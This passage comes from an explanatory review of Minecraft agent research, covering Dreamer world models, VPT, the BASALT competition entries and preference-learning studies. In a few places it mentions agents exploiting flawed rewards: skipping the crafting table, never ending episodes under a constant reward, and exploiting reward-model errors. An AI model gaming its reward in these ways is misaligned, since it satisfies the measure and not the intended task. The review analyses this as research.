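The Dreamer agents show that human recordings are not always necessary. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. *Nature* published a version in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action, and improves its policy by practising in those predictions. The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks.

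According to Scientific American (2025), DreamerV3 needs about nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, while expert players take 20 to 30 minutes. The reinforcement learning in the VPT experiments used about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or 27 years of play, in addition to the videos. The two agents had different goals. Baker and colleagues also point out that all earlier agents that found diamonds had simplified controls, which make a lucky discovery much more likely. A comparison between DreamerV3 and VPT's failed run from scratch would have to allow for any difference in controls.

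Two years later, the Dreamer researchers returned to imitation. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) set out to train an agent to get diamonds using only recordings, with no practice in the game. Such a method would suit robots, for which trial and error can be slow and dangerous. Their agent, Dreamer 4, uses an ordinary mouse and keyboard and must choose more than 20,000 actions to reach a diamond.

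Dreamer 4 first learns a world model from videos, only a small share of which need to show the player's actions. It next learns to clone the recorded actions and predict the recorded rewards. It then practises inside the world model, using the predicted rewards in place of real ones. A frozen copy of the cloned policy again serves as the prior, with a KL penalty of constant weight 0.3. Hafner and colleagues report that this was the first agent to get diamonds purely from recordings, and that it did much better than a version of VPT trained only on recordings while using 100 times less data.

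The penalty in Dreamer 4 is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}})$, with the two policies in the opposite order from VPT's. In the furnace example, lowering the probability of an action from 0.1 to 0.001 now gives a penalty of 0.10 instead of 0.37, while raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 gives 0.37 instead of 0.10. The agent is therefore penalised less for dropping human habits than for doing things that people rarely did. This suits an agent that practises in a learned simulation, since the simulation is probably least accurate for behaviour that is missing from the recordings.

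### Tasks without a programmed reward

VPT and both Dreamer agents had a programmed reward for their diamond tasks, so their results are better evidence about exploration than about learning what people want. To write VPT's reward, the team worked backwards from the diamond pickaxe and listed everything a player needs, which let them reward progress long before the agent had a diamond. Nobody can write a similar list for a beautiful waterfall, and an agent that got only a single score at the end of each attempt would learn much more slowly.

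Even VPT's list of rewards sometimes encouraged the wrong action. After making a wooden pickaxe, a player should pick up the crafting table, because it is needed again to make the stone pickaxe. But the quickest way to earn the next reward is to leave the table behind and dig straight down for stone.

DreamerV3 weakens one argument for imitation, that learning from scratch would take too much human time. Nine days is 216 hours, and DeepMind's annotators marked recordings of about 30,000 hours of play. If people could reward an agent as promptly and consistently as a program does, they might teach it a single task from scratch in a reasonable amount of time. But a program can detect a new item with certainty, while a person watching an untrained agent would have to judge which of its aimless movements brought it closer to a waterfall. The Playhouse agents also had to learn hundreds of thousands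 of different requests, not a single task.

The findings about the KL penalty should carry over to learned rewards, because a policy can forget its skills whatever the source of the reward. But the best weight for the penalty may be different. Baker and colleagues reduced it over time so that the agent could eventually maximise the reward, even if this took it far from human play. That makes sense if the reward is right, but a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged, as DeepMind's 2022 paper on human feedback points out. An agent that moves far from the prior may therefore receive unreliable rewards. This gives researchers who use a learned reward a reason to keep the penalty or to collect new judgements as the agent changes.

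Dreamer 4's method could in principle use people's ratings of a waterfall as its reward instead of a program's points for a diamond, since it learns to predict whatever numbers accompany the recordings. The diamond experiment doesn't test this, and a policy trained in a simulation could exploit mistakes in the reward model and the world model at the same time.

### Vision-language models as priors

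DeepMind's 2022 paper suggested that large models trained on internet data could provide broader priors and reduce the amount of human data an agent needs. Developers have since built agents this way, by training a vision-language model further to produce actions. Such a model already has some ability to recognize a village or a waterfall, whereas MIA had to learn to recognize objects from recordings in the Playhouse. It can't yet steer a player across a river, so developers still use human play to teach it the controls.

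SIMA 2 builds on Gemini, but its training also included reinforcement learning, so its doubled success rate doesn't show how much Gemini contributed. In Minecraft, Hafner and colleagues trained agents to imitate human play, starting from either the Dreamer 4 world model or Gemma 3, an open vision-language model from Google. The agent that started from the world model did better. For a fixed task in one game, a model that has learned how that game works may therefore be a better starting point than one with broad knowledge of language and pictures. But the comparison used the diamond task, which doesn't require the agent to understand unusual requests. The vision-language model might have more of an advantage if the task were to build a house "in the style of the village".

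## Which methods won the Minecraft competitions

A BASALT team could give its agent a goal by writing code, such as a rule to empty the bucket at the top of a mountain, or by having it learn from recordings of people. Both winning teams, KAIROS in 2021 and GoUp in 2022, combined the two. They wrote scripts for building, labelled thousands of pictures to train a network to detect when to run each script, and used imitation learning for moving around the landscape. Each year's second-place team relied almost entirely on recordings.

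### The 2021 results

The table gives the scores Shah and colleagues published for the top four teams and the organisers' behavioural cloning baseline. A score of zero is the average of all eleven entries on a task. The six teams not shown averaged between −0.10 and −0.49.

| Team | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
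| obsidian | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| mina | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

KAIROS owed its first place entirely to the waterfall task, which contributed 0.70 to its average of 0.67; the other three tasks together lowered the average slightly. Its waterfall score of about 2.8 was close to 3.02, the highest score possible with eleven entries under this normalisation, which an entry reaches only if the other ten tie exactly. KAIROS averaged −0.05 over the other three tasks and did no better than the baseline at finding caves. Over the same three tasks, obsidian averaged 0.74, NotYourRL 0.69 and mina 0.30.

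### KAIROS: a script with learned parts

The team came from the US Army Research Laboratory, Columbia University and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. It described its agent in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021). The agent follows a state machine, a program that works through a list of steps and moves to the next one when a condition holds.

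On the waterfall task, the agent walks around until it is at the top of a mountain. It then places a few blocks to make the waterfall taller, looks down, empties the bucket, walks forward to get away from the water, turns around and throws the snowball to take a picture of the waterfall.

To detect the mountain top, the team trained a classifier on 81,888 frames from the human recordings. People had labelled each frame with any of 12 conditions that applied, such as being inside a cave, facing a wall or having animals in view. More than half of the labels were "none", and fewer than 1 per cent were for animals inside a pen. A network trained on this mixture could do well by ignoring the rare conditions. The team therefore drew examples of class $i$ with a probability proportional to

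$$1 - \frac{N_i}{M},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of labels for that class and $M$ the number for all classes. This raises the share of the rarest class in the training examples from 0.8 to about 8 per cent.

The agent also had to remember where it had seen animals. The rules did not let it read its position from the game, so the team estimated the position from the agent's actions. A walking player covers 0.216 metres per step, so 100 steps forward moved the agent 21.6 metres on its map. If a wall blocked the way, the agent stayed where it was but its position on the map kept moving.

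To build pens and houses, KAIROS's agent looked for open, level ground and then ran a script that replayed a human demonstrator's recorded actions. Replaying a recording does not adapt the house to the style of the surrounding village, and KAIROS's house score was close to average.

The team ran its own comparison to find out which parts of the agent mattered. Seven people made 268 comparisons among the full agent, a version that explored at random instead of using cloned navigation, an agent trained only by cloning, and recordings from the organisers' demonstrations. The table shows TrueSkill ratings for how well each did the task.

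| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 24.3 | 15.2 | 21.9 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| Script with random exploration | 24.3 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 25.8 | 24.2 |
| Full agent | 25.1 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 23.8 | 25.5 |
| Human demonstrators | 32.9 | 24.4 | 33.9 | 39.1 | 32.6 |

The script clearly helped. The full agent averaged 5.2 points more than the cloned agent, with a standard error of about 1.2 if the errors on the four tasks are independent. The benefit of learned navigation is less certain, at 1.3 points with a standard error of about 1.0, and the version without it did better on the house task. On the cave task, all three agents scored within a point of each other. The cave script only searches for a cave and throws the snowball once inside, so it contains little human knowledge that a cloned agent lacks.

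The judges also found the full agent more human-like than the cloned one, although the cloned one had learned only from people. Goecks and colleagues attribute this to the full agent's scripted routine for getting out of water, since the cloned agent had no such routine and got stuck. KAIROS also won the competition's prize for the most human-like agent.

On the waterfall task, the judges preferred the full agent to the human demonstrators in 70 per cent of direct comparisons. But the demonstrators were a weak baseline, because they had not always been able or willing to do the task as described. The 2.1-point gap between the two ratings is also no larger than its standard error.

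KAIROS's success is consistent with the organisers' argument against hand-written rewards. A script only has to produce one good enough waterfall, while a reward function has to score every waterfall an agent might make. KAIROS never defined "scenic", because water falling from a mountain top usually looks fine from a few steps away.

### obsidian: a reward and a policy from one function

The obsidian team used only the organisers' recordings, without extra labels or judgements, and trained its agents with IQ-Learn (Inverse Q-Learning). A Q-function gives each action $a$ in a situation $s$ a number $Q(s,a)$, roughly the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning works out the Q-function from a known reward, whereas IQ-Learn fits a Q-function to the human recordings, and the reward can then be calculated from it.

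IQ-Learn belongs to a family of methods called soft Q-learning, in which the Q-function determines both the policy and the value $V$ of being in a situation:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}.$$

The reward for an action is the part of its Q-value that the next situation $s'$ does not account for:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

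where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose that an agent on a cliff has a Q-value of 2 for pouring out its water and 1 for walking on. The policy then pours with a probability of 73 per cent. If both actions lead to situations with a value of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the reward is 1.1 for pouring and 0.1 for walking on.

IQ-Learn needs only one training loop because a single Q-function represents both the reward and the policy, whereas GAIL trains a policy and a discriminator against each other. KAIROS had tried GAIL but gave up on it because it was impractical with image observations and a limit of four days of computing.

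The obsidian agents also practised in Minecraft, and the algorithm learned from both these attempts and the recordings of human players. Unlike plain cloning, practice lets an agent experience situations that the human players never got into. But it gave no new information about the goal, because nobody judged the attempts.

The team gave its policy a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. According to Shah and colleagues, this helped the agent keep up actions that take many steps, such as swimming, and helped the waterfall agent learn to stay nearby after pouring the water and end the episode there. The team also kept a few hand-made rules. One let the agent end an episode only if the policy gave that action a high enough probability, because the agent otherwise tended to stop too early.

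The same method, with small adjustments, produced all four agents, and each scored above average on its task. NotYourRL's four agents also scored above average on their tasks. That team had planned to use a reward model but submitted agents trained only by imitation.

None of the top teams used live human feedback, although the rules allowed up to ten hours of it during training. KAIROS's labels described frames of human play, not its agent's behaviour. The 2021 results therefore provide evidence about learning from demonstrations and labelled frames, but almost none about learning from comparisons.

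### The 2022 results

In 2022, the organisers' cloning baseline was a version of VPT trained further on recordings of the four tasks. Milani and colleagues' table also includes two human experts and an agent that acted at random.

| Player | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human expert 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
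| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

The text of the same paper gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, but GoUp's scores on the four tasks add up to 2.91 and average 0.73.

GoUp's lead came from the waterfall and the house. On the cave and the pen, GoUp and UniTeam were nearly level, with averages of 0.30 and 0.29. GoUp came closest to the experts on the waterfall, where it scored 0.73 below the weaker expert, and was furthest behind on the pen, by 2.18. Leading animals to a pen is probably harder to script than building a wall, because the animals move around and the agent has to keep adjusting.

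### GoUp: scripts for building

GoUp noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around, finds a suitable target and then does something there. Its agent walked using VPT, which the team had trained further on the organisers' cave recordings. It found targets using networks that the team had trained on hand-labelled frames from the recordings: 10,000 for caves and holes, 4,000 for animals, 10,000 for flat ground and 1,750 for mountain tops. GoUp labelled less than a third as many frames as KAIROS, perhaps because it adapted existing image-recognition networks for some of this work.

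The scripts also checked the networks' output. When the network detected flat ground, the agent made some test movements, and the script compared pictures from before and after. If the ground was uneven, the agent dug out or placed blocks to level it. If that failed, it tried elsewhere.

GoUp's agent built houses from scripted modules for pillars, walls and doors. It had to face exactly the right way to place blocks accurately, so the script detected straight lines in the picture and used them to correct the agent's direction. KAIROS replayed building actions without this correction. The house scores were all close together in 2021, but in 2022 GoUp's was more than a point higher than any other team's.

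### UniTeam and voggite: two ways to use recordings

UniTeam's agent looks for the recorded moment that most resembles its own situation and copies what the player did next. Members of the team describe a later version in detail in a paper by Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*. VPT turns the recent frames into a list of numbers, $z$, and the software does the same in advance for every moment in the recordings. The distance between the current situation and recorded moment $k$ is

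$$d_k = \sum_i \big|z_i - z_i^{(k)}\big|.$$

The agent copies actions from the recorded moment with the smallest distance to the current game. The software keeps computing this distance as the game and the recording move forward. It starts a new search when the distance passes a threshold or, in the competition version, after 128 steps (6.4 seconds).

The agent can be given a new task with new recordings alone, without further training. Copying may also make it more decisive. If half of the players walk around a tree on the left and half on the right, a cloned policy gives both directions the same probability and may waver between them, while an agent that copies one player for several seconds goes around on one side.

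The method works less well when the exact position matters. If the agent stands one block away from where the recorded player stood, copying the player's actions may put a fence post in the wrong place. UniTeam's results fit this explanation, since it had the best cave score but was close to average on the three building tasks.

The voggite team changed behavioural cloning to give rare actions more weight. Standard cloning weights every recorded step equally, but an average waterfall recording has about 1,680 steps and the player needs to pour the water in only one of them. Shah and colleagues suspected that this was why the 2021 baseline walked up to waterfalls without making any. If weight is inversely proportional to frequency, for example, a step whose action occurs once in 1,680 steps counts 840 times as much as a step whose action occurs half the time.

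The team also wrote rules for actions that mark a new stage of the task. For example, after the agent starts to build, a rule makes it less likely to walk forward. So even this entry, the closest to plain cloning, contained some hand-written knowledge of the tasks. To speed up its experiments, the team ran all the recordings through VPT once, stored the results and trained only a small network on them. Milani and colleagues later used a similar design for the example training code in *BEDD*.

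UniTeam and voggite finished 0.07 apart, which is probably too close to tell which agent was better. Both were well ahead of the cloning baseline. All the teams had the same recordings, so the way a team used them made a difference.

### A contest for learning that code could win

The organisers wanted to promote learning from human feedback, but the judges saw only videos and chose which agent did the task better. They could not tell from a video whether an agent had learned to make a waterfall or was following a script.

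In their proposal, Shah and colleagues hoped that scoring teams on four different tasks would encourage general methods over solutions hard-coded for each task. This didn't work in 2021, because one excellent result could make up for three ordinary ones in the average. If each team's worst task had decided the ranking, obsidian would have won with 0.15 and KAIROS would have come third with −0.23. In 2022, however, GoUp would have won under that rule too, so the change would not have prevented scripts from winning.

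The resource limits also favoured hand-written code. A team had four days of computing to train all four agents, and AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* rules page mentions a single graphics processor as the previous year's hardware. The rules limited live human feedback but not the time programmers spent on scripts. The organisers had predicted that scripting agents by hand would take more work than training them from demonstrations. The competition could not test this because the ranking did not account for how long each team had worked.

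One of the organisers defended the open rules in the discussion under *BASALT A Benchmark for Learning from Human Feedback*, writing that developers of real systems know the task in advance and that the competition should not ban strategies those developers could use. The open rules also had a practical advantage. MineRL Diamond's organisers had to inspect entries for forbidden methods and keep explaining what was allowed, whereas Shah and colleagues received hardly any questions about their rules.

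This is a good defence if the aim is to find out whether anyone can get an agent to do these four tasks, but a weaker one if the aim is to find methods that will work on other tasks. GoUp's script for doors is useless for digging a canal, whereas obsidian and UniTeam could start on that task once someone had recorded people doing it.

The organiser relied partly on reputation to discourage solutions based on special-case rules in the benchmark that was to follow the competition. Researchers were unlikely to publish such a solution, the organiser reasoned, because "that would be an embarrassing paper". But KAIROS published a paper about its state machine in December of the same year and presented the mixture of code and learning as its main contribution. That mixture was a reasonable engineering choice within the limits of the competition.

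The organisers' remedy in 2022 was to pay for interesting research separately. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* (2022) lists $5,000 for entries that taught something new, including negative results, alongside $14,000 for the top three. Five advisers each chose one team. Two chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt, one chose KAIROS and none chose GoUp.

KABasalt and KAIROS both worked on learning from people's preferences and scored slightly below the cloning baseline. KAIROS had won with a script in 2021 and finished ninth of the eleven listed teams a year later. Milani and colleagues describe it as a team that followed the intent of the competition even though this lowered its rank. The research prizes rewarded that choice, but a team that mainly wanted to win still had good reason to write scripts. For future competitions, Milani and colleagues recommended giving entrants several working examples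 of the intended methods to build on.

The teams differed in skill and effort as well as method, so neither leaderboard is a controlled comparison. In 2021, only about five teams did anything other than modify or extend the cloning baseline. KAIROS's own comparison is better evidence because one team built all three agents, but it covers only one script and one fairly simple form of cloning.

### Results since the competitions

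The same announcement offered $100,000 for human-level performance on at least three of the four tasks. To qualify, judges had to prefer an agent to human demonstrations at least half of the time. KAIROS's 2021 agent would have met that standard on the waterfall task, at least with the team's own seven judges. But after both competitions, Milani and colleagues concluded that no agent had matched human performance.

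The *BEDD* benchmark sets conditions for testing new agents against the 2022 entries. An agent may use only the picture on the screen, the game must be unmodified, the landscapes must come from a fixed list, and people must do the judging. One search for preprints on agents tested on these tasks since mid-2023 found no results that met these conditions, but the search was narrow and such results may well exist.

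The closest result comes from the UniTeam members' 2023 paper, which included only one of the four BASALT tasks, finding a cave. Malato and colleagues gave each method the same 100 of 5,466 recordings and ran it for ten episodes on each of 20 landscapes. The agent that copied from the most similar recorded situation found a cave in 40 per cent of episodes. Three sizes of VPT, trained further by cloning, found one in 15, 25 and 30 per cent, and GAIL never did.

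These figures can't be compared with the 2022 leaderboard. The researchers chose landscapes they knew had caves, and a classifier, not a person, decided whether the agent had spent five seconds in one. They also removed the escape key, so the agent did not have to recognise that it had reached one. Neither GoUp's agent nor any human player took part. With only 20 landscapes, even the ten-point lead over the largest VPT model could be partly due to chance.

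## Pairwise preference learning in Minecraft

The retrospectives of the two BASALT competitions describe three teams that tried to improve an imitation-trained agent with a reward learned from pairwise preferences: NotYourRL in 2021, and KAIROS and KABasalt in 2022. NotYourRL left the learned reward out of its final entry, and the other two teams scored slightly below the organisers' behavioural cloning baseline. Later studies of pretrained game agents got better results, but mostly on tasks that a program could score.

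### NotYourRL's automatic labels

NotYourRL based its method on the Atari agents of Ibarz's team. A Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each action, first learned to imitate the human recordings. The software then repeated four steps: collect preferences between short clips, train a reward model on those preferences, train the Q-network on the model's rewards, and use the Q-network to play new episodes. To make learning easier, the team simplified the controls so that the agent could turn the camera only in fixed increments and could not sneak, sprint or press "forward" and "backward" together.

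The team ran short of time, so a program labelled the clips instead of people. It followed three rules:

- A clip of a human beats a clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent beats a clip of a policy that acts at random.
- A clip from later in an episode beats one from earlier.

The rule about later clips assumes that most of the progress comes towards the end of an episode. This is plausible for a person who climbs a mountain and then makes a waterfall. But if the agent wanders around for five minutes without building anything, the program still labels its last clip as better than its first, even though it is no better.

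On all four tasks, the reward model picked the preferred clip more than 80 per cent of the time, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour. NotYourRL therefore submitted the Q-network trained by imitation alone. The team finished third and also won the organisers' prize for creative research. Shah and colleagues suggest that the rewards did not help because the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task.

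### What an accuracy of 80 per cent can hide

A hypothetical example shows how a reward model can be accurate and useless at the same time. Suppose that 60 per cent of the pairs set a human against the agent, and the model always classifies these correctly. In the other 40 per cent it guesses, and is right half the time. Its accuracy is then

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8.$$

The model could achieve this by giving every human clip a score of 5 and every agent clip a score of 0. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts a 99 per cent chance that a human clip beats an agent clip, and a 50 per cent chance for either of two agent clips. An agent that pours water off a cliff would get the same reward as one that walks into a lake.

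A constant reward can even be harmful. If it is positive, the agent gains by never ending the episode, just as Hopper, a simulated leg, earned points by standing still. Since comparisons don't fix the overall level of the scores, the constant could also be negative, and the agent would learn to end the episode immediately.

A reward model will probably give somewhat higher scores to agent clips that look more human. This can help if the resemblance is relevant to the task. The discriminator in DeepMind's Playroom also learned to distinguish people from agents, and its reward improved agents that were still learning by cloning. But NotYourRL's agent turned its camera in fixed steps, while the recordings presumably show people turning smoothly. A reward model could recognise human clips from this difference alone, and the agent couldn't remove the difference because it had no action for turning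 smoothly.

*DIP-RL* (2023) provides some evidence that labels of this kind can work. It also infers preferences by comparing human demonstrations with the agent's behaviour. On a tree-chopping task in Minecraft, its agent matched the human maximum for logs collected in one episode and was competitive with other methods, although its learning was not very stable. The maximum is a generous measure because an agent can match it with one good episode and many bad ones.

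These labels also suit tree chopping better than making a waterfall. A person chopping trees is doing the task for much of the recording, so the task itself is largely what distinguishes the human clips. A player making a waterfall needs to pour the water only once, so most clips presumably show someone walking.

NotYourRL could have tested its reward model more directly by asking people to compare pairs of the agent's own clips and checking how often the model's preferences matched theirs. These are the comparisons that matter, because reinforcement learning selects among the agent's own behaviours. The published figure of 80 per cent is not broken down by type of pair.

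### The attempts with VPT

In 2022, KAIROS entered a new agent trained with Preference-Based IQ-Learning (PIQL). During training, people watched pairs of videos of the agent attempting the task and chose the better one. The team trained a reward model on these choices. They attached it to the VPT network as an additional output, called a reward head, so it could use what VPT had already learned about Minecraft images.

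Milani and colleagues describe four terms in PIQL's training objective:

| Term | What it uses | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | Human recordings and the agent's own play | Imitating the recordings |
| Reinforcement learning | The reward model | Behaviour that people prefer |
| Behavioural cloning | Human recordings | Choosing the same actions as the players |
| KL penalty | The policy from the previous round of training | Changing only a little in each round |

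The IQ-Learn and reinforcement learning terms train the same Q-function. IQ-Learn adjusts it to give high values to the human players' choices, while reinforcement learning adjusts it to fit the reward model. These aims can conflict when, for example, judges prefer a waterfall at a more scenic place than most players chose. The reward model then favours that place, but IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning pull the agent back towards the players' choices. If the reinforcement learning term has a small weight, the result will be close to ordinary imitation, however good the reward model is. The retrospective doesn't report the weights or the number of comparisons the team collected.

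KABasalt planned to train its agent first to imitate demonstrations, then on preferences inferred from those demonstrations, and finally with a reward model trained on people's comparisons. Its main contribution was connecting VPT to Imitation and Stable-Baselines3, two widely used libraries for training agents. The interfaces were incompatible, so the team had to build policies and reward models from VPT that the libraries could use. The team was still developing the system after the competition. Milani and colleagues describe reward modelling as the team's aim but do not say how much preference training the submitted agent had received.

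KAIROS scored −0.36 and KABasalt −0.38, compared with −0.32 for the cloning baseline. These differences are too small to show that preference training made either agent worse. Results on individual tasks were mixed. KAIROS scored 0.08 above the baseline on the cave and 0.22 below it on the pen, while KABasalt scored 0.14 below it on the cave and 0.11 above it on the house.

### Possible reasons for the weak results

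The artificial labels most likely explain NotYourRL's result, and Shah and colleagues expected that real human feedback would have made the reward model more useful. But artificial labels can't explain why KAIROS, which used human comparisons, also failed to beat the baseline.

Teams may have had too little feedback for pairwise preference learning. The competition's rules allowed at most ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks, or 150 minutes per task if a team divided it equally. The judges needed about five minutes to compare two videos and answer the questions about them. At that rate, a team would get 30 comparisons per task. At the pace of the backflip experiment, people could compare more than 2,000 pairs of short clips in the same time, but a clip of one or two seconds would rarely show whether an agent was making progress on building an animal pen.

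Computing power was also limited. When the organisers retrained the finalists' agents, each team had four days on 12 processor cores and one Nvidia Tesla K80, a graphics card launched in 2014. One day per task allows 288 five-minute episodes at normal game speed. By comparison, OpenAI's VPT experiments used about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes for reinforcement learning. Teams could experiment for longer on their own computers, but the training code they submitted had to work within these limits.

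Engineering problems are enough to explain KABasalt's results. The team spent much of its effort making the software work, and its submitted agent may have learned little or nothing from preferences.

None of this rules out a weakness in preference learning itself. To test the method, a team would have to train the same agent twice, once with preferences and once without, using the same recordings and the same amount of computing, and then have people compare the results. Neither competition included such a controlled test. NotYourRL came closest by looking at its agent's behaviour before and after training on the reward model, but its labels did not come from people.

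### A choice of three exits in a console game

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested each stage of such training separately in a small part of Bleeding Edge, an online team game for the Xbox. A player starts at one of four points on an island and runs for about ten seconds to one of three jump pads, which launch the player onto the main island. The aim was to make the agent always choose the same pad, using only the picture on the screen.

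The team first trained a policy with 103 million parameters by cloning 9,875 hours of human play. It reached one of the pads in 56 per cent of episodes, mostly the middle one. They then cloned 300 selected recordings, 100 for each pad, which raised the success rate to 89 per cent and made the agent choose more evenly among the pads. An agent trained on the 300 recordings alone failed about twice as often. When it missed a pad and hit the wall behind it, it kept running into the wall, while the agent trained on both datasets could turn around, which none of the 300 recordings showed.

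A program then compared the agent's runs. It ranked runs that reached the chosen pad highest, then runs that reached another pad, then runs that reached none. When two runs had the same outcome, it ranked the shorter one higher. Using a program let the team vary the number of comparisons without worrying about human mistakes.

After training on about 100 comparisons, the reward model agreed with the program on more than 90 per cent of pairs of new runs. This took few recordings because every run can be paired with every other. Fifteen runs provide 105 pairs, and the full set of 1,000 provides 499,500.

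This reward model processed the images with the cloned agent's network. A second model, which received random combinations of the pixel values instead, did worse. For the right-hand pad, its accuracy fell to about 20 per cent as the number of comparisons grew, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Jelley and colleagues suspect that it had learned to give higher rewards to short runs from one starting point, because 84 per cent of the successful runs to the right began there.

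The agent then practised for 9,600 episodes, which took about a day. After each run, the training algorithm made the actions in that run more likely in proportion to the run's score. If the best run scored −1 and the worst −3, the order would be correct but the algorithm would make the actions in both less likely. The team therefore rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1, and called this a crucial detail that is often overlooked.

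The agent learned to go to the left pad consistently, even with a reward model trained on 100 comparisons. With the right pad as the goal, it succeeded only about 40 per cent of the time. It fell short because it almost never did anything the reward model could reward when it began at the two right-hand starting points, not because of the reward model itself. Only 1 per cent of its successful runs to the right began at those points, although half of all episodes do. An agent that learned perfectly from the left-hand points and nothing from the others would succeed 50 per cent of the time, so 40 per cent is about what one would expect.

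Cloning the 300 selected recordings caused this problem by making the agent's routes less varied. The original agent, whose routes were more varied, learned the two directions about equally well when the team trained it with the same reward models, but it learned more slowly and reached a lower final success rate.

The researchers found a better solution, which they call preference fine-tuning. They chose the 20 per cent of runs with the highest predicted reward and trained the agent to imitate those runs before it began to practise. It then learned to reach either pad almost every time. In Minecraft, this approach could make a rare success, such as a well-placed waterfall, more common, but only if the agent had already produced at least a few examples.

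### Preferences against cloning in Minecraft

Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, came closer to the comparison that BASALT lacked. They started from two pretrained Minecraft agents that accept a goal. GROOT takes a video of the behaviour, and STEVE-1 can take text. Each agent converts the goal into a list of numbers that influence every action. The researchers adjusted only these numbers and left the policy unchanged. GROOT had 512 of them, compared with 86 million parameters in the whole network.

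The agent first attempts a task many times. In most of the experiments, a program then used the game's reward to select the 180 best and 180 worst attempts, and paired them. To learn from the pairs, the team used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method developed for language models that does not need a separate reward model. If $A$ is the preferred attempt and $B$ the other one, the loss is

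$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{\pi_g(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \ln\frac{\pi_g(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}.$$

Here σ is the logistic function, $\pi_g(A)$ is the probability that the agent with the adjusted goal $g$ would choose every action in attempt $A$ in the same situations, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)$ is the same probability with the goal it had before training. The constant β was 0.6. At first the two goals are the same, so Δ is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of $A$ by 1 and lowers that of $B$ by 1, Δ becomes 2 and the loss falls to 0.26. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β times each logarithm in place of a reward model's score.

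The team also trained GROOT to imitate the best attempts without using the bad ones. On a task that involved mining obsidian, the original agent succeeded 42 per cent of the time. Preference training raised this to 57 per cent, while imitating the best attempts lowered it to 18. On three other tasks, imitation changed the results little, while preference training improved them by 15 to 34 per cent. Zhao and colleagues argue that an agent can't learn from good examples alone which of its common habits to avoid. Both methods used the same agent and the same good attempts, so this comparison is much clearer evidence for preference learning than any result from the competitions.

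Adjusting only the goal also helped the agent cope with new surroundings. Training the whole network on preferences raised success on the obsidian task to 62 per cent in the places where the agent had practised, higher than with the adjusted goal. But in changed surroundings, such as a different landscape or starting position, the fully trained agent succeeded 6 per cent of the time and the agent with the adjusted goal 8 per cent. The adjusted goal did better in changed surroundings on all six tasks compared, though some of the differences were small. Like a KL penalty, freezing the policy protects skills that the agent already has.

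Across 17 tasks, the average improvement was 72 per cent for GROOT and 82 per cent for STEVE-1. These averages depend heavily on tasks where the agent had hardly ever succeeded before training. On one task, GROOT's success rate rose from 1.2 to 7.4 per cent, an improvement of 517 per cent. The median improvement for GROOT was 34 per cent. For STEVE-1 it was 30 per cent, excluding two tasks where the agent never succeeded before or after training. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs some successful attempts to learn from.

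Small gains on short tasks can add up when a longer task depends on several of those short tasks. The team connected GROOT to a planner that broke crafting an item into steps and gave each step to the agent. The success rate for the hardest of five items rose from 38 to 65 per cent.

Almost all of these preferences came from the game's own reward, and the researchers removed building tasks from their main test because the game provides no reward for them. The results show that comparisons can improve a pretrained agent when the labels are reliable, but they don't cover BASALT tasks like making a waterfall or building a house.

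Only one task, climbing a nearby hill, involved human judges. The team trained on 40 good and 40 bad attempts, and people then ranked the agents. The agent with the adjusted goal received a TrueSkill rating of 26.0 and the original agent 24.8, each with an uncertainty of about 0.9. If the errors are independent, there is an 83 per cent chance that preference training made the agent better. Under TrueSkill's default settings, an agent with that lead would win about 58 per cent of matches, so about 150 matches, not counting draws, could have shown whether the improvement was real.

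## Learning a reward from marked moments of progress

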